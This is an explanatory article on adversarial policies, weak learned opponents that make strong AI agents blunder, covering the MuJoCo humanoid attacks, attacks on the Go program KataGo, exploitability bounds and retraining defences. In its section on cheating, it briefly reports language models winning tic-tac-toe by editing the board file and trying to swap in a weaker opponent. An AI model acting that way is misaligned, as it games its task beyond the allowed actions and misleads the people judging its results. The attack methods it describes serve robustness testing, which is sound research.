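# Adversarial policies: how weak opponents beat strong AI agents, and what that means for testing autonomous systems

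## What an adversarial policy is and how its success is measured

An adversarial policy is an AI opponent that learns to beat one particular AI agent by making it blunder. It is usually bad at the task itself. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the idea with simulated humanoid robots, some of which lost to opponents that fell over and stayed down. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers that beat KataGo, a program far stronger at the board game Go than any human, although the same attackers lose to amateurs. These results matter for testing autonomous systems because an agent can do well against every opponent its developers tried and still lose reliably to one they didn't think of.

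A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In these systems the rule is a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. *Reinforcement learning* sets the network's parameters. The agent acts and collects rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to favour the behaviour that brought more reward over the whole run. Later rewards usually count for a little less, through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the agent is trained to maximise $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

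In a competitive game, the agent also needs an opponent. In *self-play*, that opponent is the agent itself or a saved earlier version of it. This requires no human teachers, and the opponent improves as the agent does. But the agent only meets opponents that play roughly as it does, so it may have weaknesses that none of them would exploit.

### Freezing the victim

The formal setting is a two-player *Markov game*. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted, and a reward function for each player. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the two actions. With $\alpha$ for the attacker and $v$ for the agent under attack, the *victim*, Gleave and colleagues write the game as

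$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_v), T, (R_\alpha, R_v)).$$

In Go, the state is the board with its history, the actions are the legal moves, and the reward comes at the end. A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because in a partly cooperative activity, such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. For example, a car that always brakes to avoid a collision will give way to anyone willing to cut in.

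If both players keep learning, the attacker is chasing a moving target. So the attack assumes a *frozen* victim, whose policy $\pi_v$ stays the same throughout. In each state the attacker picks an action, the victim's action is a random draw from $\pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$, and the game moves on. From the attacker's side that draw is just one more source of chance, like a die that the environment rolls. It can therefore go into the transition function, as an average over everything the victim might do:

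$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v).$$

The reward absorbs the victim in the same way:

$$R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_v, s'), \quad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s).$$

This leaves a problem with one decision-maker, known as a Markov decision process, $M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$. The second player is now part of the environment.

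Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show this in full. Suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, and never changes. A win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing. For anyone facing this player, the game is now a slot machine with three levers:

| Attacker always throws | Against rock (1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Average per game |
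|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The attacker only has to find the policy that does best against the victim, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it. Even an attacker who knows the rules or the physics perfectly needs this search, because the transition function $T_\alpha$ also depends on how the victim behaves, which can be observed only in play.

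Gleave and colleagues argue that freezing is realistic because developers commonly deploy trained models with fixed weights. In safety-critical work, they say, the standard practice is to validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. This precaution also gives an attacker a target that does not change.

### Exploitability, and why an attack only bounds it

The *value* of a zero-sum game is the average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the other side does. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0, and throwing each sign a third of the time secures it. A *best response* is the policy that earns the most against one given opponent. The *exploitability* of a victim is the gap between the two:

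$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_v) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_v) - u^*_\alpha,$$

where $u_\alpha$ is the attacker's expected payoff and $u^*_\alpha$ is the value of the game to the attacker. The best response to the rock-heavy player is to throw paper every time. It earns 0.25 per game, the value is 0, and so the exploitability is 0.25. (Some works apply the word to a whole set of strategies at once. In *ApproxED* (2023), for instance, it measures how much the players could gain by changing strategy one at a time.)

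A perfect player would never find this out. Someone who throws each sign a third of the time averages exactly 0 against the rock-heavy player, the same as against anyone else. Strong play limits a player's own losses without seeking out the opponent's mistakes. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measured this in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker. A nearly unexploitable program won only about 30% as much from a weak learned agent as a best response could have. Matches against strong opponents are therefore a poor way to measure exploitability.

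Computing exploitability exactly requires working through the entire game tree, which is feasible for toy versions of poker but not for Go, which has something like $10^{170}$ positions. In practice, researchers train an attacker and measure how much it wins, which gives only a *lower bound*. Exploitability is the maximum over all possible attackers, so no single attacker can exceed it, and most will fall short. Against the rock-heavy player, an attacker that threw paper 60% of the time and rock 40% would earn 0.15, understating the weakness by two fifths. An attacker that always threw scissors would lose, and its trainer might conclude that the victim had no weakness.

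Timbers and colleagues measured how far their neural-network attacker fell short of the best possible one in cases where the best possible result is known. Against a random player in Leduc poker, it found 86% of the available gain. Against a player who always calls in a simplified two-player Texas hold'em, it found 69%. In chess, their attacker learned to beat an agent saved after 50,000 training batches but could not beat the same agent after 100,000 or more. They attribute this to a lack of signal, since an attacker that never wins has nothing to learn from. A low win rate alone therefore can't show whether the victim is robust or the attacker failed to learn.

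Exploitability has another limit in games like chess and Go, where nothing is hidden and the result is a win, a draw or a loss. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that resigns on move one, since a best response beats both every time. The strong program is still better because the line that beats it is harder to find, so an account of an attack has to include how much effort the attack took.

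### Telling an exploit from better play

An adversarial policy wins through a *non-strategic exploit*, which relies on a specific blunder by the victim and not on general skill. Beating the victim isn't enough to show this, since a better player would beat it too. Wang and colleagues therefore test for it with three pairings, in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the attacker. A cycle like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, is called *non-transitivity*, and no single ranking of strength fits all three results. If the attacker had beaten the victim through general skill, it should have beaten the ordinary player too.

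In Go, the ordinary player was one of the researchers, a novice who beat both of the attackers that the team had trained against KataGo. The stronger attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public server and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers may have played below their best against humans, because they choose moves by predicting the opponent's replies and were still predicting KataGo's. The team doubts that a correct model of the human would have changed much, because the attackers often did badly even against other versions of KataGo. Gleave and colleagues completed their cycle with a copy of the victim that could not see its opponent. This copy played worse than the original against normal opponents but far better against the attacker.

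The cycle needs a further condition, that the attacker used far less training than the victim. Wang and colleagues want to exclude the degenerate "attack" of training KataGo for longer than the victim, or letting it search deeper before each move. The third pairing should catch a player like that, but whether it does depends on which ordinary player was chosen. The condition also matters when the cycle holds. Perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so every victim has losing lines somewhere. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find one, memorise it and still lose to beginners. It would pass the three-way test but show only that the victim is imperfect. An attacker that succeeds with little training shows that the victim's weakness is easy to find.

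*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines a victim's *training-compute robustness* as the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a set share of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. If the share is one half, a copy of the victim qualifies, because it wins half its games against the original. Repeating the victim's training produces that copy with 100% of the victim's training computation, and an attacker who can read the weights can copy them without any training. A 50% win rate therefore doesn't count as a successful attack if training the attacker took as much computation as training the victim. Experiments can give only an upper bound on training-compute robustness, because nobody can try every way of training an attacker, and one that needs less computation may exist. As before, finding a better attacker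 can only make the victim look less robust.

Adversarial policies reportedly take little training compared with their victims, though the figures depend on what is counted. Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers for under 3% of the victims' time steps. Wang and colleagues estimated that their two Go attackers used 0.13% and 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second attacker played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but its later games took more computation because it faced copies of KataGo that searched at length before every move. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate of KataGo's training computation, which lowered that attacker's share from 14% to 10%. They also list one attacker at 467% of its victim's training computation, but that victim was a new network with a short training run, and the figure includes all the computation inherited from an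 earlier attacker. The additional training against that victim still took less computation than training the victim did.

Adversarial policies differ from ordinary good preparation only in degree. There is no agreed percentage at which "far less" begins, and the ordinary player could be a beginner or a club champion. An attacker at 17 kyu has some skill and can play a recognisable game of Go. Human competitors do a mild version of the same thing when they prepare an opening that one particular rival handles badly. The clear cases are those where the attacker is very weak and the victim very strong.

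### What the attacker may touch, and what it may know

An adversarial policy acts only through moves that any participant could make, so it has to confuse its victim by standing, moving or playing in a certain way. Most research on attacking such agents has instead assumed that the attacker alters the victim's inputs directly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this an *evasion attack*, in which someone modifies a sample, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model's output changes. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, studies an attacker who adds small bounded errors to what some agents in a team observe. Gleave and colleagues point out that people on the street can change a self-driving car's camera image only in physically possible ways, and cannot repaint single pixels or delete a building.

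Papers use the term "adversarial policy" in different ways. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for a network that learns what noise to add to the victim's observations, which is the input-altering attack. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to an attacker that controls bystanders, which share the victim's environment but take no direct part in its task.

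Using an adversarial policy is also different from cheating. In the tic-tac-toe experiments of *Winning at All Cost* (2025), language models won by editing the file that stored the board, and some tried to swap the opponent's program for a weaker one. KataGo's attackers could only place stones or pass. The distinction can still be awkward to apply. The Go attacker of Timbers and colleagues won by exploiting how computer rules score a finished board, where human players would have removed the dead stones and given the victim the game. The win was legal under the rules in force, but how much it matters depends on whether the agent will ever have to work under those rules.

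The last part of a *threat model*, the list of assumptions about an attacker, is what the attacker knows about the victim. With *white-box* access, the attacker can read the network's weights. Gleave and colleagues allowed only *black-box* access, in which the attacker could play the victim as often as it liked and observe its actions. Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, allowed *gray-box* access, in which the attacker can run the victim's network on any input but cannot see the weights. This helps in Go because the attacker can check how KataGo would answer a move before playing it. Other authors define these terms differently. Under NIST's definition, even a black-box attacker may send queries to the model, while *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes an attacker that cannot even read the observations it disturbs.

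Gray-box access is easy to get when the victim is open-source or for sale, because the attacker can run their own copy. Wang and colleagues also tried their attack on Go programs it had never trained against, which they describe as an extreme case of a black-box attack. The attack won a small share of those games.

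## Simulated humanoid robots beaten by opponents that fall down

The attacks that gave adversarial policies their name took place in four small sports contests between robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Gleave and colleagues attacked trained players that Bansal and colleagues had published for these contests in 2018. The players were among the best available at the time, and self-play was supposed to have made them robust to a range of opponents.

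In *You Shall Not Pass*, two humanoid robots start face to face, and the runner has to reach a finish line behind the blocker. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty kick with a kicker and a goalkeeper. In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids share a round arena, and a player wins by staying upright after the other has fallen. *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each robot senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints. It also receives the positions of its opponent's joints, so the opponent's posture is a direct input to the victim's network.

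The victims had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes actions that turn out better than expected more likely, but limits how much the policy can change in one update. The attacker received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so it got no guidance on how to win. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. The team trained five attackers per victim, each from a different random starting point, and kept the best one.

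### Winning without standing up

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker plays the blocker. It drops to the ground in a contorted pose and never stands up, and the runner falls over even though the two never touch. The attacker wins 86% of games this way, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker from the collection, which tries to get in the runner's way. In Kick and Defend, the attacker plays the goalkeeper. It also stays on the ground, and it beats most of the kickers more often than the ordinary goalkeepers do.

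An attacker can't win by falling down in Sumo Humans, because it loses at once if it falls over. Instead, it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attackers won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents. Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rules to count a fall before any contact as a loss instead of a draw. Under the original rule, an attacker that made its victim fall without touching it would only draw. In Sumo Ants, the attackers won few games.

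Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent could beat the victims, which had never practised against a robot lying on the floor. They used two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one whose motors exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. They won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, but a goalkeeper there wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so even a useless one wins some games. In You Shall Not Pass, the limp robot ends up on the ground just as the attacker does, yet the runner gets past it almost every time. The attacker must therefore have learned something more specific about how to lie on the ground.

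### Blinding the victim

The attacker might still have won by some physical means, such as obstructing the runner. To find out, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" copy of the victim. They replaced its readings of the opponent's position with fixed values from a typical start of a game, so its network received the same input wherever the opponent went. The attacker's policy stayed the same. These are the runner's results in You Shall Not Pass:

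| Runner | Wins against the ordinary blocker | Wins against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53% | 14% |
| Masked | 22% | 99% |

The masked runner, which cannot observe its opponent, does worse against the ordinary blocker but wins nearly every game against the attacker. If the attacker had been blocking the runner's path, the masked runner would still have run into it, so the attack must work through what the victim observes. The experiment also rules out clumsiness as the reason the runner lost, since the same network wins with the same body once it cannot observe the attacker's posture.

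Masking is no use as a defence, because the masked runner loses almost four in five ordinary games. But it does show that giving an agent more to observe can make it perform worse. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average for having extra information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner's network, however, had learned to use the opponent's position in ordinary games and kept responding to it when doing so was harmful.

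Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim becomes easier to attack as the attacker controls more of its inputs. Researchers had reported something similar for image classifiers. In the two sumo games, the opponent's joint positions supply 24 of the victim's inputs in the human version and 15 in the ant version. The attackers did much worse in the ant version, which fits the hypothesis. But the evidence is thin, because the comparison covers only two kinds of body, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple than a two-legged one, whatever it observes. Hiding only some of the humanoid opponent's joints from the victim would have been a cleaner test.

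### Inside the victim's network

To see how the attacker affects the victim, Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations (the outputs of internal units) of the victim's policy network as 128 numbers at each time step. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to activations recorded while the victim played an ordinary opponent. The model gives a probability to any new set of activations, so it can measure how unusual the network's state is when the victim plays a different opponent.

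The attacker produced the least probable activations, though the random opponent's were only slightly more probable. Other ordinary opponents mostly produced activations about as probable as fresh data from the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where even theirs were as improbable as the random opponent's. The team also used a technique called t-SNE to map the activations in two dimensions. In Kick and Defend, the attacker's points lay apart from the ordinary opponent's and were more scattered than the random opponent's.

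So the attacker pushes the victim's network into states that are rare in normal play. But rarity alone can't explain the attacker's wins, because the random opponent produced states almost as rare and hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. Most unfamiliar states seem harmless, and training finds the few in which the victim's response makes it fall. The analysis doesn't identify which features of the attacker's pose are responsible.

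### Retraining the victim

One defence is to train the victim further against the attacker that beats it. When Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. However, a runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to play well against the ordinary blocker. A second runner, retrained against both in random order, did better, but the ordinary blocker still beat it in 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining.

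Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had before retraining, and they also beat the original runner. They won in a different way, by lying flat on the ground so that the runner tripped over them. The team found this encouraging because the retrained runners no longer fell over without contact, and proposed retraining on a larger scale against a growing pool of attackers. Tripping a runner is also closer to what a blocker is meant to do, so it is less clearly a non-strategic exploit.

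### How often the attack works

In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) later ran the same method in You Shall Not Pass from eight random starting points. The adversary's win rate averaged just above 50%, far below the earlier 86%, and they attributed the gap to the choice of starting points.

The best run gives the better estimate of exploitability, and a real attacker would also discard the failed runs. The average matters when estimating how much training an attack takes. The figure of under 3% of the victim's training covers only one run, and all five together come to between 7% and 15%. An average run also wins only slightly more often than the ordinary blocker, so a tester who ran the attack once could easily miss how vulnerable the runner is.

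Wu and colleagues tried to make the training more dependable by aiming it at the victim's decisions. While their attacker plays, two extra networks learn from the games. One imitates the victim's policy, and the other predicts what the victim will observe next. Together they estimate how the victim would have reacted to a different action by the attacker. The attacker then maximises its usual PPO objective plus a bonus,

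$$\lambda \left( \lVert \Delta a_v \rVert_1 - \lVert \Delta o_v \rVert_1 \right),$$

where $\Delta a_v$ is the predicted change in the victim's next action, $\Delta o_v$ is the predicted change in its observation, and the bars add up the sizes of the changes. The bonus is largest when a small change in what the victim observes produces a large change in what it does. The weight $\lambda$ goes up at moments when the victim's choice depends heavily on the attacker. Wu and colleagues estimate this with saliency methods, which measure how sensitive a network's output is to each input.

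With the bonus, the attacker won about 60% of games on average, and it reached 50% after 11 million steps, compared with 20 million for the original method. In a simulated game of Pong, its average win rate rose from 90% to 100%. The timing of the bonus mattered, since the attacker did no better than the original method with a constant weight and won only about 40% of games with a random one. Giving the attacker the victim's real network instead of the imitation made almost no difference, so keeping the weights secret would have done little to protect these victims from an attacker who could observe their inputs and actions. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) also trains an imitator of the victim, and adds the imitator's predictions of the victim's next actions to the attacker's observations.

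### Games that are not strictly zero-sum

Gleave and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for its own success, which in a zero-sum game is the same as rewarding it for the victim's failure. But many games penalise both players for a draw or give small rewards during play, so an attacker can raise its own score without doing the victim much harm. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore trained the attacker to maximise $V_\alpha - V_v$, its own expected reward minus the victim's. To do this, the attacker has to know the victim's rewards.

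The change made the most difference in StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which players collect resources and build armies. The attacker won 98% of games there, compared with 31% using the original method. In Sumo Ants, the attackers still rarely won. But a player that leaves the arena without having touched its opponent gets a draw, so the attacker learned to jump off and avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Gleave and colleagues' attackers had no reason to learn this, because their reward treated a draw as a loss.

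Guo and colleagues also repeated the masking experiment. The victim's rate of winning or drawing rose from 26% to 98% in You Shall Not Pass and from 14% to 94% in Kick and Defend, which confirms the original finding with a different attacker. Masking changed nothing in Sumo Ants, because it doesn't stop the opponent from jumping off. In StarCraft II the rate rose only from 2% to 24%. Guo and colleagues read this as a sign of a stronger attack, but the attacker may simply have become good at StarCraft, in which case its 98% win rate would be a poor example of an adversarial policy.

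The two teams' retraining results explain part of the forgetting that Gleave and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues retrained a runner only on games against their attacker. It then beat that attacker more than 95% of the time but won just 16% of its games against a regular opponent. They suspected that the one-sided training was the cause. Guo and colleagues mixed in ordinary games, and their retrained runner won 59% of its games against a regular opponent, compared with 60% before.

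Retraining against a weak attacker gave little protection from a stronger one. A StarCraft II victim retrained against the original attacker avoided defeat in 87% of games against that attacker, but in only 4% against Guo and colleagues' attacker. When they retrained a victim against their own attacker, it avoided defeat in 89% and 99% of games against the two attackers. The attackers did not train again after the victims changed, so these figures do not cover adaptive attacks.

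### Rewards and programs written by language models

In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) use OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the attacker's reward function. GPT-4o receives a description of the game and proposes four candidate rewards, and the researchers' program briefly trains an attacker on each. A second copy of GPT-4o compares the results and picks the best reward, which guides the next four proposals. The process needed four rounds and 32 calls to GPT-4o.

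A further stage trains an extra network to find critical states, the moments when a mistake by the victim does the most damage. The network picks a limited number of moments at which to replace the victim's action with a random one. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim failed in 52% of games when left alone, 57% with random actions at random moments, and 79% with random actions at the chosen moments. The random actions are used only to locate the weak points. The attacker never overrides the victim's actions, but it earns extra reward for disturbing the victim's decisions at those moments.

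Jiang and colleagues compared the full method with the two older ones. They also tried it on simulated highway driving, with smaller success rates. In the humanoid games the attackers won as follows:

| Game | Win-or-lose reward (2019) | Reward difference (2021) | GPT-4o reward and critical states (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 91% |
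| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 65% |

The original method's 51% in You Shall Not Pass agrees with the average that Wu and colleagues found, and the new method's 85% is about what the best of the five original runs reached in 2019. So the later work may have done more to make the known weakness easier to find than to reveal a deeper one.

A detailed reward also makes the wins harder to interpret. In Sumo Humans, GPT-4o's reward gives points for standing tall and upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, and it puts more weight on aggression as the attacker improves. This is close to a description of good wrestling, so an attacker trained on it may win partly through general skill. The kneeling attacker of 2019 had no such guidance.

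In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents running on Anthropic's language model Claude write attack programs meant to stop a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, from walking three metres to a goal. Another coding agent writes the defence. After each of eight rounds, both sides receive the results and the code their opponents used. These attacks are not adversarial policies in the strict sense, because the attacker can send false messages inside the robot's software, such as faked readings from its balance sensor.

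The contest still resembles the retraining experiments. When faked tilt readings kept toppling the robot, the defending agent lowered the largest tilt its filter would accept, and the robot then reached the goal in two of three runs. The attacking side then switched to other inputs. Over the eight rounds, 30 of 40 attacks stopped an undefended robot. With the defence running, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against those same attacks. Benaharon and colleagues ran the humanoid contest only once, so a repeat might have gone differently.

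### Attackers that are bystanders or teammates

The humanoid attackers were the victim's direct opponents, but in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker controls only bystanders. A bystander may not have access to the victim's scoring rules, so it is rewarded for visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victim and delays to its task. It also observes only part of the scene, so a second network, trained on the final outcome of each game, learns to estimate the reward at each step from that partial view.

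On four StarCraft II maps, the victims won 95% to 100% of games without the attack and 0% to 10% with it. The attack also worked in two simulated driving scenes, though less well at an intersection than on a highway. These figures don't distinguish between confusing the victim and getting in its way, because a reward for delay encourages both. A masking experiment like the one from 2019 would help tell them apart.

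Retraining again made the victims worse at games without an attack. On one map, the retrained victims won 80% of games under attack, up from none, but their win rate without any attack fell from 95% to 35%. The same work tested a defence from *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) that has mathematical guarantees. A victim with this defence won 82% of games under attack at first, but only 38% after the researchers changed the number of attackers and trained them again. The guarantees don't cover this second test, because they assume a zero-sum contest between two players.

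Testing agents with adversarial teammates raises a different problem, which Gleave and colleagues avoided by studying only zero-sum games. In a cooperative task, an attacker trained to minimise its teammate's reward can simply refuse to cooperate. No victim could do well with such a partner, so the failure isn't evidence of a weakness in the victim. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) therefore require the attacker to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one partner it could have.

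They illustrate this with a small game in which the victim chooses A or B. Its partner has one action that takes a point from both of them whatever the victim does. An ordinary attacker always picks that action, but the rationality rule excludes it. Against a victim that always plays A, the attacker must then pick an action that fails with A but would have been right with B. The victim can learn from this loss. Its best defence is to play A and B equally often, which guarantees it an average of half a point with any rational partner.

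Lauffer and colleagues add a third agent, the manipulator, to find such attackers in larger games. The attacker trains only to cooperate well with the manipulator, which keeps the attacker rational. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the habits the attacker learns will work badly with the victim. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the attacker with the victim. Because the attacker works well with at least one partner, its failures with the victim show which reasonable partners the victim cannot work with.

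## Two learned attacks on the Go program KataGo

The humanoid victims were among the best of their kind but still clumsy, and more training might have removed their weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, which plays Go far above human strength. It was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 and had learned from more than 50 million games against itself. The team expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems are vulnerable too. Czarnecki and colleagues had also given some theoretical reason to expect the attack to fail. They argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which should leave little room for a weak player that beats a strong one.

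KataGo was also a practical target because it is open source, which makes gray-box access easy, and its developer, David Wu, has published the networks saved throughout its training.

### The rules of Go that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, so capturing one large group can decide a game. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent would have to fill both at the same time to capture it.

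A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring used in these experiments, each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that only their stones surround. White gets an extra 6.5 points for moving second.

A game of Go usually ends with some stones inside enemy territory that could not survive if play continued. Human players agree that these stones are dead and remove them before counting. Automatic scoring can't rely on such an agreement, so computer matches often use the *Tromp-Taylor rules*, which count every stone still on the board as alive. A player who wants dead stones removed must capture them before passing.

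### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The first, usually called the policy network, gives a probability for each legal move. The second, the value network, estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The two share most of their layers, and their input includes the scoring rules because KataGo trains under many variants of them.

KataGo can play straight from the policy network, without looking ahead. Normally it first runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds it to the tree. When it is KataGo's turn in some position $x$, the walk follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

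$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, \hat\pi(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over the positions examined after move $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy network's probability for that move, $S$ counts the positions examined from a given point onwards, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high policy-network probability that the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turn, the walk follows the move that KataGo's own network rates as worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo tends to play the move that the search examined most. The number of positions it examines per move is its number of *visits*.

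Training also relies on search. After each self-play game, the policy network learns to predict the moves the search selected, and the value network learns to predict the winner. The next search starts from better predictions.

Wang and colleagues estimated that without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits it plays better than any human. They put its rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the top human player. They calculated these figures by chaining results between different programs, which assumes that a rating earned against one opponent carries over to others. That assumption fails for adversarial policies but is more plausible for ordinary players.

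### Training an attacker against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker using *victim-play*, a modified version of KataGo's own training process. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It learns only from positions where it was the attacker's turn to move, because learning from the victim's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The attacker's search needs a change too. KataGo's search uses one network for both sides, which makes sense when a program plays itself. An attacker that did this would expect the victim to play as it does and would never plan for the victim's particular mistakes. In *adversarial Monte Carlo tree search*, the attacker chooses its own moves in the tree much as before, but at the victim's turns it asks the victim's network for the reply. The researchers built two main variants:

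- The *sampled* variant draws the reply from the victim's policy network. This is an exact model of a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates one that does.
- The *recursive* variant runs a complete search for the victim at each of the victim's turns in the tree. This models the victim correctly but multiplies the cost by the victim's number of visits.

Training used the sampled variant with 600 attacker visits per move, even against victims that searched.

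The attacker's network began with random weights. Gray-box access did not allow copying the victim's weights, and Wang and colleagues also thought a random start would help steer training toward finding weaknesses instead of producing a stronger Go player. The attacker's network was also small, and each evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation needed for the victim's network.

An attacker that starts as a random network loses practically every game against KataGo, so it would learn very little at first from wins and losses alone. KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end of the game, and the attacker can learn to do this even from games it loses.

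The attacker trained against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. It played an early saved version of KataGo until it won more than half its games, then moved on to a later version. The second attack's curriculum had 28 stages. It began with a network as small as the attacker's own and reached the strongest version, playing without search, at stage 11. After that, the victim's search visits roughly doubled with each stage, up to 131,072, and the attacker had to win 75% of games to advance.

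### The passing attack

The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of running time on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre processor), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker takes a small territory in one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game.

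Suppose Black, the attacker, holds a corner of 80 points. White, the victim, controls the other 281, which contain 70 white stones, 15 scattered black stones and 196 empty points. Human players would remove the 15 dead stones, and White would win by about 200 points. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the scattered stones stay. If the 196 empty points form one connected region, it touches stones of both colours and counts for neither player. Black then scores $80 + 15 = 95$ and White scores $70 + 6.5 = 76.5$.

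In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it didn't. After its last move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. The attacker's value network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they are very different from the positions it met in self-play.

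The attacker learned a more effective strategy than random play. A program that plays random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but most of those wins depended on White's 6.5-point bonus. The trained attacker won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

### Whether the passing attack wins on a technicality

The first version of the paper, which appeared in November 2022, contained only this attack, and Go players were unimpressed. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the forum of the Online Go Server, one player objected that the researchers hadn't beaten KataGo: "they just beat the server, or the ruleset". Every ruleset on that server includes a step for removing dead stones, so KataGo would have won the published games there. Commenters on the forum LessWrong made the same objection in *Adversarial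 policies beat professional level Go AIs*, and some suggested that KataGo was sensibly playing by human rules while the researchers scored the games by different ones.

That explanation was wrong. KataGo had trained under the rules of the experiment and received them as an input, and its options for human-friendly passing were switched off. According to Wu, games under exactly these rules made up a few percent of its training data, or 10% to 20% counting variants with irrelevant differences. The rules soften Tromp-Taylor slightly by removing dead stones before scoring, but only from territory whose surrounding groups are *pass-alive*, meaning that the opponent could never capture them even if their owner passed on every turn. KataGo passed before its surrounding groups were pass-alive. One LessWrong commenter withdrew the objection after checking this definition.

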